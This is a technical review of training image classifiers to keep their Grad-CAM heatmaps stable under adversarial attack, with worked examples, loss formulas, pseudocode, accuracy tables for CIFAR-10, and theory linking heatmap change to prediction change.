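# Grad-CAM Heatmaps as Training Targets for Adversarial Robustness, and Their Cost in Clean Accuracy

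## Grad-CAM, adversarial training and the two kinds of accuracy

An image classifier computes a score for each class in a fixed list and assigns the picture to the class with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters over the image and produce, layer by layer, grids of numbers called feature maps. The scores alone don't show which part of the picture produced them. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heatmap, which is a coarse grid of values laid over the image. The values are high where the image content raises the score of a chosen class.

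An attacker can usually make a classifier of this kind output a wrong class by changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. When the predicted class changes, the heatmap usually changes too. This suggested that training the network to keep its heatmap stable under attack might also keep its prediction from changing.

There is decent evidence that adversarial attacks change Grad-CAM heatmaps, but the link between those changes and wrong predictions is looser than using heatmaps as training targets requires. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues, 2022) trained five convolutional networks to recognise 50 people's faces and attacked them with perturbations of increasing size. It then measured how much each photograph's heatmap changed under attack, with 0 meaning no change.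 For the network ResNet50, the average change rose from 0.128 at the smallest perturbation to 0.292 at the largest, which cut accuracy from about 91% to 71%. The smallest perturbation changed the heatmaps without reducing accuracy.

An attack can also change a network's prediction while a heatmap stays in place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*, where they altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network gave the class "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The heatmaps for the two animal classes still landed on the animals. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) found that attacks on small images badly distorted the heatmap for the true class, while the heatmap for whichever class the network predicted stayed in the same region. Both findings come from a handful of example images, so they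 give little evidence of how often either pattern occurs. They do show that any claim that a heatmap moved needs to state which class the heatmap belongs to.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, compared heatmaps over larger sets of images and several attacks. The heatmaps typically shifted slightly and stayed close to the original region, but the shift varied widely between images. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, succeeded 100% of the time in their tests but left a large number of heatmaps almost unchanged.

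### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only for networks with a simple ending. Such a network reduces each of its last feature maps to a single number by adding up (or averaging) the values at all positions, and a linear classifier turns those numbers into class scores. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that the classifier gives to map $k$ when it scores class $c$. The score is

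$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

Swapping the order of the two sums leaves the score unchanged and exposes a map inside it:

$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

This map is the CAM heatmap, and its values sum exactly to the class score, a property known as completeness.

Many networks do not end so simply, and rebuilding them has a price: in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the version of the VGG-16 network that supports CAM misclassified about three percentage points more images than the original. Grad-CAM avoids the rebuilding. Where CAM reads its weights off the classifier, Grad-CAM measures how sensitive the class score is to each feature map. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to every value in the map and averages those derivatives over the map's $Z$ positions:

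$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero by the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the regions that raise the class score. Negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture, and the maps localised objects less well without the ReLU. In a network that ends like CAM's, with global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative of the class score is the same at every position of a map, so $\alpha^c_k$ equals $w^c_k$ up to a constant factor and Grad-CAM gives the CAM heatmap with its negative part removed.

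A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of four cells each, and the network averages each map and multiplies the averages by 4 and −2 to get the score of the class "dog":

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\4&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The averages are 1.5 and 2, so the score is 4 × 1.5 − 2 × 2 = 2. Raising any cell of the first map by one unit raises the score by 4/4 = 1, and raising any cell of the second lowers it by 2/4 = 0.5. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 1 and −0.5, and

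$$1\cdot A^1-0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{ReLU}\;}\;\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Most of the evidence for "dog" is in the top left corner. Before the ReLU, the four values add up to 2, which is the score. After it, they add up to 4, because the ReLU sets the negative value in the bottom left corner, the evidence against "dog", to zero.

That lost corner matters for the defence. If an attacker raises the bottom left cell of the second map from 4 to 12, the score drops from 2 to −2, and any class with a score of zero would then score higher. The heatmap after the ReLU doesn't change.

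Grad-CAM heatmaps are also coarse. VGG-16 ends in maps of 14 × 14 cells, and software enlarges the resulting heatmap to the size of the photograph. The versions of ResNet-18 commonly trained on very small images end in 4 × 4 maps, so each heatmap consists of sixteen numbers.

In many papers on heatmap-based training, "attention" usually means a heatmap computed from a convolutional network after it has produced its output. Lorenz and colleagues, for example, call Grad-CAM heatmaps "attention maps", and Kotyan and Vargas write of a network losing "attention". These heatmaps are different from the attention weights of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models and many newer vision systems. A transformer computes its attention weights while producing its output, and they determine how much each part of the input draws on the others.

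### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Let $x$ be an image with true class $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong even though the perturbation $\delta$ is small. "Small" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a limit $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget, which is written $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. The usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change it by at most 8.

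An attack is a procedure for finding a harmful $\delta$ within the budget. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, takes a single step. Training a classifier involves a loss $\mathcal L$, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

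$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f_\theta(x),y)\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ its parameters. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no attack within the budget could do better. Real networks curve, and the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide a few steps away.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the curvature by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

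$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(f_\theta(x_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any pixel that exceeds the budget to its limit. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. A number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. The extra steps make the attack much more effective. Lorenz and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 that classified 95.32% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, the success rate was 59.21% for FGSM and 99.88% for PGD.

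The person running PGD still has to choose settings such as the step size and the loss, and a bad choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of those choices. It runs four attacks in a fixed configuration: two variants of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one that searches for the nearest misclassified point, and one that uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail to change that classification. Lorenz and colleagues are unsure whether AutoAttack is better than PGD, but the adversarially trained networks in the table below all score lower under AutoAttack.

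Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a particular attack with a stated budget, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing the attack. It cannot exceed clean accuracy if the attacker may also leave images unchanged. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attack within that budget, because the attack used may miss perturbations that a better one would find. It misses many when the defence produces misleading gradients, a problem called gradient masking.

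### Training on attacked images

The most dependable defence so far is to train on adversarial examples. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017, as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that increases the current network's loss the most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly, so in practice training runs PGD against the current network for each batch of images and updates the parameters on the perturbed images.

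Using ten attack steps per update multiplies the computation needed for training several times over. Replacing PGD with FGSM reduces that computation, but in *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe how training can then fail. At some point, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), accuracy against PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy against FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. When they tested one such network with FGSM at different budgets, its accuracy was high at some perturbation sizes and very low at others, because it had learned to resist little besides the particular step used in training. Testing it only with FGSM at the training budget would have made it appear highly robust.

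TRADES, a variant by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues from 2019, splits the objective in two:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct classification of the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to penalise any difference between the network's class probabilities on the clean image and on the attacked one. The second term doesn't use the true label, so a network that gave both images the same wrong class probabilities would incur no penalty from it. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and a larger β generally brings more robust accuracy and less clean accuracy. Several of the heatmap losses have the same structure but compare heatmaps instead of class probabilities.

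### Why clean accuracy falls

Adversarially trained networks nearly always do worse on ordinary images than normally trained ones. The best known explanation is that some features that make a classifier accurate are easy to attack, so a robust classifier has to do without them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument precise with an artificial problem.

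Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class label 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean of ±0.03 is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03 for class +1, and do the reverse for class −1, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always ±1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

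The accurate classifier is fragile, the robust one loses five points of clean accuracy, and no other classifier avoids this tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's clean error rate is $e$, its robust accuracy is at most $e\,p/(1-p)$. At 99% clean accuracy and $p$ = 0.95, this limit is 19%. More training data would not raise it, since it comes from the problem itself.

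Photographs may not resemble this problem. People recognise them accurately and are not fooled by pixel changes of 8 in 255. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie much farther apart than twice the usual budget, so a classifier could in principle be right on all of them and on every image within the budget of them. This suggests that much of the trade-off comes from how networks learn.

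Limited data is one possible explanation for why robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which each class is a cloud of points with normally distributed noise around a centre in $d$-dimensional space. At suitable noise levels, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier with high clean accuracy, but a robust classifier needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d/\log d$. This is because a classifier estimated from one example has a small error in each of its $d$ weights. The effects of these errors mostly cancel when the noise in a test image is random, but an attacker can push every pixel in the direction that exploits them. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) extend the model and prove that on the order of $\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples can close the gap.

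With a fixed training set, the shortage also lowers clean accuracy. Ordinary training has to put each training image on the right side of the boundary between classes, while adversarial training has to put the image's whole neighbourhood there. The resulting boundary is more convoluted, so it tends to misclassify new images.

Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images near the decision boundary, whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the normal budget. Weakening the training attack on these images alone hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitably chosen weaker attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on all the other images sharply reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore sacrifices at least some clean accuracy without gaining robustness, and a better training objective could in principle recover that accuracy.

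Another explanation for the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is that the two training objectives conflict. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that minimise a weighted sum of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. Each loss has a gradient that indicates how to change the parameters, and the two gradients partly cancel when they point in different directions. The paper measures this conflict on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and proves an upper bound on it that grows with the square of the attack budget, although the actual conflict may be smaller than the bound. Its proposed method adjusts the gradients and raises clean accuracy in the paper's tests, but the robustness results are harder to trust. ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD falls only from 74% to 70% when the budget quadruples from 8/255 to 32/255, and it is more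 likely that the attack uses its budget poorly than that the network withstands such large perturbations.

### Current figures on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues retrained the common baselines in 2026, which gives a recent reference level. They averaged three runs at the usual budget of 8/255 and, as is conventional, compared methods without outside training data. MART is a relative of TRADES that puts extra weight on images the network already gets wrong. WideResNet-28-10 is considerably larger than ResNet-18.

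| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| MART | ResNet-18 | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.35% | 57.15% | 51.88% |

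Adversarial training with PGD gives a clean accuracy roughly 12 points below the 95.32% of the normally trained ResNet-18 that Lorenz and colleagues attacked, but raises robust accuracy from almost zero to just under 50%. TRADES lowers clean accuracy by another three points and raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point.

MART beats plain adversarial training on ResNet-18 by 1.8 points under PGD-10, but it has no lead under AutoAttack. Many reported gains from heatmap losses were measured under PGD, so a gain of a point or two could disappear under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures for the ResNet-18 rows also vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, so a smaller gain cannot be distinguished from noise.

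Simple changes to other parts of training can matter as much as a new loss. In a second comparison, which Wang and colleagues compiled partly from earlier papers, plain adversarial training with parameters averaged over the course of training reaches 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack on the closely related PreActResNet-18. Its robust accuracy is about three points higher than in the first row of the table, with no loss of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues' own method, built on a framework that includes such averaging, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the twelve methods compared, at 51.65%, with 82.76% clean accuracy. The leading entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, score well above all of these, but they use far larger networks and millions of synthetic training images.

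## How a heatmap becomes part of the training loss

Heatmap-based training adds one term to the objective that training minimises:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(H_\theta(\tilde x),T\big).$$

The first term is a classification loss. The image $\tilde x$ is clean in ordinary training and usually attacked in adversarial training. The second term, the heatmap term, uses $D$ to measure how far the network's own heatmap $H_\theta(\tilde x)$ is from the target heatmap $T$. The number λ sets how much a heatmap mismatch counts relative to a classification error.

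The heatmap depends on the network's parameters, so gradient descent can reduce the mismatch between the heatmap and its target by changing those parameters. Researchers hope that a network with the right heatmap also relies on the right evidence. The earliest losses of this kind were designed for that purpose, and most were unrelated to adversarial attacks.

### Early losses aimed at wrong evidence

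In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun trained networks to keep the input gradient small, a technique they called double backpropagation. The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of a class score, with respect to each pixel, and Drucker and LeCun wanted networks that did better on new data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty selectively. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, and the loss penalises the squared gradient there:

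$$\lambda\sum_d\Big(m_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log p_k(x)\Big)^2.$$

Here $m_d$ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 elsewhere, and $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. One of their tests used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. With a penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

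If someone marks every pixel, the penalty discourages sensitivity across the whole image, which makes it a possible defence. For small perturbations, an attacker with budget ε can raise the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so a smaller gradient limits the damage. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on small images of digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted FGSM images made to fool other networks, and at large perturbations they generally did better than adversarially trained ones. But they seemed vulnerable when the attacker used the defended network's own gradients, which is the setting that robust accuracy now normally refers to. On photographs of house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training protected against such attacks better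 than either did alone. The adversarial training and most of the accuracy tests used single-step attacks, so these results provide little evidence about robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

*Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced GAIN (guided attention inference network), which moved the penalty from pixels to Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers worried that a classifier trained on photographs in which every boat is on water would learn to recognise the water instead of the boat. GAIN computes the heatmap during training and penalises its squared difference from a mask of the object. Another term, which needs no mask, penalises any score the class still gets after the highlighted region is erased from the image. This pushes the heatmap to cover the whole object. Adding only this term improved the heatmaps used by a system that outlines objects, raising its average overlap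 with the correct outlines from 50.7% to 55.3%.

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced human importance-aware network tuning (HINT) for networks that answer questions about images. Such a network may answer that bananas are yellow whatever their colour in the image, because that is the usual answer. HINT trains the network to be most sensitive to the regions that people looked at when answering, and it used human data for 6% of the training set. On a test set whose common answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose by about 7 points to 46.73%.

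### Choosing the target, the class and the distance

Defences against attacks often use the network's own heatmap as the target. Int and Int2, for example, compare its heatmaps for the clean and the attacked image. This needs no annotation, but the target may be wrong. If the clean heatmap for "boat" lies on the water, the loss will keep it there. Other methods use a teacher network's heatmap or a mask drawn by a person. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a grey version of the photograph as an easily made substitute for a mask.

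A low value of the heatmap term in the loss means that the network's heatmap is close to its target, whether or not the target marks good evidence. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to detect fake irises with a classification loss plus the mean squared distance between the network's heatmap and a target heatmap. Some of the targets came from people and others were deliberately misleading, but the loss had the same form in both cases.

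Each heatmap also explains a particular class, and a successful attack makes the model predict the wrong one. If the loss used heatmaps for the predicted class, it would then compare a heatmap for "dog" with one for "airliner". HINT uses the true class because, as Selvaraju and colleagues argue, nobody can define the correct evidence for a wrong answer. Ross and colleagues instead summed over all classes, as in the formula above. This was slightly more stable than using the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary. Ross and Doshi-Velez later got slightly better accuracy under FGSM by using the gradient of the true-class loss, although that version was sometimes more sensitive to λ.

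A photograph with several labelled objects has several true classes, and the heatmap for each class requires its own backward pass through the network. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, picked one class at random for each image and found that this still guided the network effectively.

Most Grad-CAM losses use the last convolutional layer, which Li and colleagues considered the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Earlier layers respond to different content. In a face-recognition network that Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) examined in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, the middle layers were most active around the eyes, nose and lips, and the top layers were active over the whole face. They trained small networks to copy the maps of larger ones at several depths, and pointed out that on CIFAR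 images the last maps are so small that they contain little spatial information to copy.

When the target is a mask or a bounding box, the distance determines what the network may do on either side of the edge. Take an image of three cells. A box covers the first two, but the object fills only the first. The heatmap (1, 0, 0) lies on the object alone, and (1, 1, 1) covers everything. Rao and colleagues compared four losses, and by their formulas the two heatmaps score as follows, with lower values being better:

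| Loss | What it discourages | Heatmap (1, 0, 0) | Heatmap (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Any difference from the box | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Low values inside the box | Infinite | 0 |
| RRR* | High values outside the box | 0 | 1 |
| Energy | A large share of the total outside the box | −1 | −0.67 |

L1 gives the two heatmaps the same loss, and per-pixel cross-entropy gives the worse one a lower loss. RRR* extends the penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* to other kinds of map. It ignores everything inside the box, so it doesn't reward evidence there. Rao and colleagues proposed the energy loss because it rewards evidence in the box without requiring it to be spread evenly. Networks trained with it focused on the object even though the boxes also contained background.

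If the target is another heatmap, the loss is often the absolute or squared difference between the two. Squaring gives more weight to the few cells that differ most. HINT compares rankings instead of values, because people's importance scores run from 0 to 1 and the network's are unbounded. Its loss penalises only pairs of regions that the network and the people rank in opposite orders.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until both terms of the loss are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ outweighed the classification loss so heavily that the network did no better than guessing. They mostly used 1,000, while GAIN uses 10 for its mask term. These numbers aren't comparable, since the size of the heatmap term depends on the distance measure and on how the method scales the maps. λ may also change during training.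 In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) kept it at zero for five epochs while they trained only the final classification layer, then raised it to 0.5 over three more.

### One training step

The following pseudocode shows a single update for a typical defence. It uses PGD as the attack, Grad-CAM as the map and the network's own heatmap of the clean image as the target.

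```
scores, maps         = network(x)              # clean pass
x_adv                = PGD(network, x, y)      # attack within the budget
scores_adv, maps_adv = network(x_adv)          # attacked pass

H     = GradCAM(scores[y], maps)               # heatmaps for the
H_adv = GradCAM(scores_adv[y], maps_adv)       # true class y

T        = stop_gradient(H)                    # treat target as constant
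distance = mean((H_adv - T)^2)
loss     = cross_entropy(scores_adv, y) + lambda * distance

weights  = weights - step * gradient(loss, weights)
```

PGD here raises only the classification loss. The attack could also try to increase the difference between the heatmaps, but then every attack step would have to differentiate the heatmap, which adds compute to training.

Without the `stop_gradient` line, the update can reduce the distance either by moving the attacked heatmap towards the clean one or by degrading the clean heatmap until it resembles the attacked one. In the extreme case, both heatmaps are blank and the distance is zero. The network could still classify correctly, because Grad-CAM returns a blank heatmap when all the evidence for a class is negative, and that class still wins if the others score even lower. Stopping the gradient removes the incentive to degrade the clean heatmap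 within a single update, but that heatmap still changes during training because the weights that produce it change.

The two terms can also favor different networks. Suppose an image has three cells, its heatmap values sum to the score of the true class, and the only other class always scores zero. The clean heatmap is (2, 0, 0). An attack cuts the evidence in the first cell to 1, and training could produce either of two networks. Network A finds extra evidence for the true class in the other cells, so its attacked heatmap is (1, 1, 1) and its score is 3. Network B does not, so its attacked heatmap is (1, 0, 0) and its score is 1. For a score $s$, the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$.

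| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Mean squared heatmap distance | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Total loss at λ = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total loss at λ = 1 | 1.05 | 0.65 |

Training favours network A at λ = 0.1 and network B at λ = 1, with the switch at about 0.4. Network B's heatmap is closer to the clean one, but its score is also closer to the point where the prediction changes, so in this case a strong heatmap term makes training favour the network that is easier to attack further.

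### Why Grad-CAM needs second derivatives

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by $\alpha^c_k$, an average of derivatives of the class score. To update the network, training has to know how the heatmap changes with the parameters, and that includes how those derivatives change:

$$\frac{\partial\alpha^c_k}{\partial\theta}=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2y^c}{\partial\theta\,\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

If a score is $\theta a^2$ for a single activation $a$, its derivative with respect to $a$ is $2\theta a$. Updating $\theta$ then requires differentiating $2\theta a$ with respect to $\theta$, which gives $2a$.

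Training software records the first backward pass as if it were more layers of the network, then runs a second backward pass through the whole record, so it never has to build the full table of second derivatives. According to Zagoruyko and Komodakis, the second pass takes about as much computation as the first. In the experiments by Ross and Doshi-Velez, an input-gradient penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while single-step adversarial training nearly tripled it. Memory use also rises because the software has to keep the intermediate results of both the forward and backward passes. In 2016 and 2017, the software did not support second derivatives for every operation, so Zagoruyko and Komodakis limited their gradient-based experiments to a simple network.

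Those timings are for gradients with respect to pixels, which require backpropagation through every layer. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer needs derivatives only through the layers after it, so it should add much less time. The added time is also a smaller share of the total in adversarial training. An update with PGD-10 already takes about eleven forward and backward passes, and by a rough count two heatmaps add the equivalent of two or three more at most. Chen and colleagues report 16% more time per epoch for their complete method, but don't state which method they compared it with.

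A network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNets do, needs no second derivatives because CAM can compute the heatmap from the forward pass alone. For other networks, an approximation that saves computation is to treat the Grad-CAM weights as constants once they are computed. The update can then change the feature maps, but it ignores how the network's parameters affect the Grad-CAM weights.

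Averaging the feature maps over their channels is simpler still. Zagoruyko and Komodakis add up the absolute values, or their squares, at each position. This requires no gradient or choice of class, but the resulting map does not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In the worked "dog" example with two feature maps, suppose an attack lowers the top left cell of the first map from 3 to 1 and raises the same cell of the second from 0 to 2. The average stays at 1.5, while the score for "dog" falls from 2 to −1.

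Results with channel averages also depend on the architecture. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network to spot damaged bottles and to match their channel averages to masks of the damage. When the researchers added synthetic images, a standard measure of how well the maps picked out damaged pixels in held-out images improved by 18.7% for ResNet50 and 18.0% for EfficientNetB0. The maps of ConvNeXt-T showed no effect, probably because its last convolution filters each channel separately, so the average contains little information about location. Classification accuracy did not change significantly for any network. The dataset had only 63 photographs of damaged bottles.

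HINT gives more direct evidence that gradients can be worth using. The question-answering network had built-in attention weights over image regions, which depend only on the part of the network before them. Selvaraju and colleagues found that applying the same ranking loss to those weights did not reduce the reliance on usual answers, because later layers could still produce answers without using the image. The gradient-based loss did reduce it. This argument is weaker for a ResNet, which has only one linear layer after its last feature maps.

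### What ReLU and rescaling remove from the signal

The ReLU in Grad-CAM sets both negative values and their gradients to zero. Suppose the mask's target for a cell is 1, but the cell's value before the ReLU is −0.5. The heatmap term has an error of 1 there, but no gradient flows back to the network through that cell. If all the cells are negative, the entire term has zero gradient and can't correct the heatmap, however large the error. An attack that only adds evidence against the true class, like the earlier one on the "dog" score, may not increase the heatmap distance.

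Many methods also rescale heatmaps before comparing them, since Grad-CAM values have no fixed range. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range:

$$\hat H_{ij}=\frac{H_{ij}-\min H}{\max H-\min H+\kappa},$$

where κ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Some form of scaling may be necessary. Zagoruyko and Komodakis, who divide each map by its overall length, stress that their method depends on it. But scaling keeps the pattern of a map and discards its strength, and the strength is what determines the class score.

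In the three-cell example, min-max scaling turns both the clean heatmap (2, 0, 0) and network B's attacked heatmap (1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0). The heatmap distance is now zero, although the attack has halved the score. Network A's heatmap (1, 1, 1) is flat, so it becomes (0, 0, 0) even though its score is the highest of the three. Scaling also exaggerates small differences in nearly flat heatmaps. It turns (1.00, 1.01, 1.00) into (0, 1, 0), so the loss reacts strongly to a difference of 0.01.

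The scaling also limits what a penalty can achieve. For undamaged bottles, which have no defect to locate, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues penalise the average of the min-max scaled map. Unless the map is flat, its highest cell stays at about 1 however weak the activation is. The penalty can therefore shrink the highlighted area, but it doesn't train the network to respond less strongly overall. For a defence, dividing both the clean and attacked maps by the clean map's maximum would preserve some of the information about strength that scaling removes. Network B's attacked heatmap would then be (0.5, 0, 0) against a target of (1, 0, 0), so the drop in its score would still add to the training loss.

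## What theory shows about heatmaps and robustness

A heatmap loss can protect a prediction only if attacks that change the prediction also change the heatmap. Such attacks provably change complete heatmaps, whose values add up to the class score. Standard Grad-CAM heatmaps are not complete, and some attacks change the prediction without changing the heatmap. Other theoretical work relates robustness to the input gradient or bounds a network's error on new images, but none of the results below proves that training with a Grad-CAM loss makes a network robust.

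### How far an attack must move complete heatmaps

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, proved that a successful attack must change complete heatmaps by a minimum amount, which depends only on the clean image. Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $H_c(x)_i$ for the value of that class's heatmap in cell $i$. Completeness means that

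$$\sum_i H_c(x)_i=s_c(x).$$

Suppose the network assigns the clean image $x$ to its true class $y$ and the attacked image $x'$ to a wrong class $y'$. The clean margin is $s_y(x)-s_{y'}(x)$. The proposition measures heatmap change by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all cells, and averages it over the two classes:

$$D=\tfrac12\Big(\|H_y(x)-H_y(x')\|_1+\|H_{y'}(x)-H_{y'}(x')\|_1\Big).$$

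The proof starts with the wrong class. By completeness, the rise in its score equals the sum of the changes in its heatmap, and a sum of changes can't exceed the sum of their absolute values:

$$s_{y'}(x')-s_{y'}(x)\le\|H_{y'}(x')-H_{y'}(x)\|_1.$$

The same argument limits the fall in the true class's score:

$$s_y(x)-s_y(x')\le\|H_y(x)-H_y(x')\|_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the scores by image gives

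$$\big[s_y(x)-s_{y'}(x)\big]+\big[s_{y'}(x')-s_y(x')\big]\le 2D.$$

Because the attack succeeded, the wrong class scores at least as high as the true class on the attacked image, so $s_{y'}(x')-s_y(x')$ is not negative. Dropping it leaves the result, Proposition 1:

$$D\ge\tfrac12\big(s_y(x)-s_{y'}(x)\big).$$

The bound does not include the size of the perturbation. Therefore, if no perturbation within the budget can move the two heatmaps by half the clean margin, none can change the prediction from $y$ to $y'$.

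An example with three cells shows why the distance has to include both classes:

| Image | True-class heatmap | Score | Wrong-class heatmap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Attacked | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | (3, 1, 0.5) | 4.5 |

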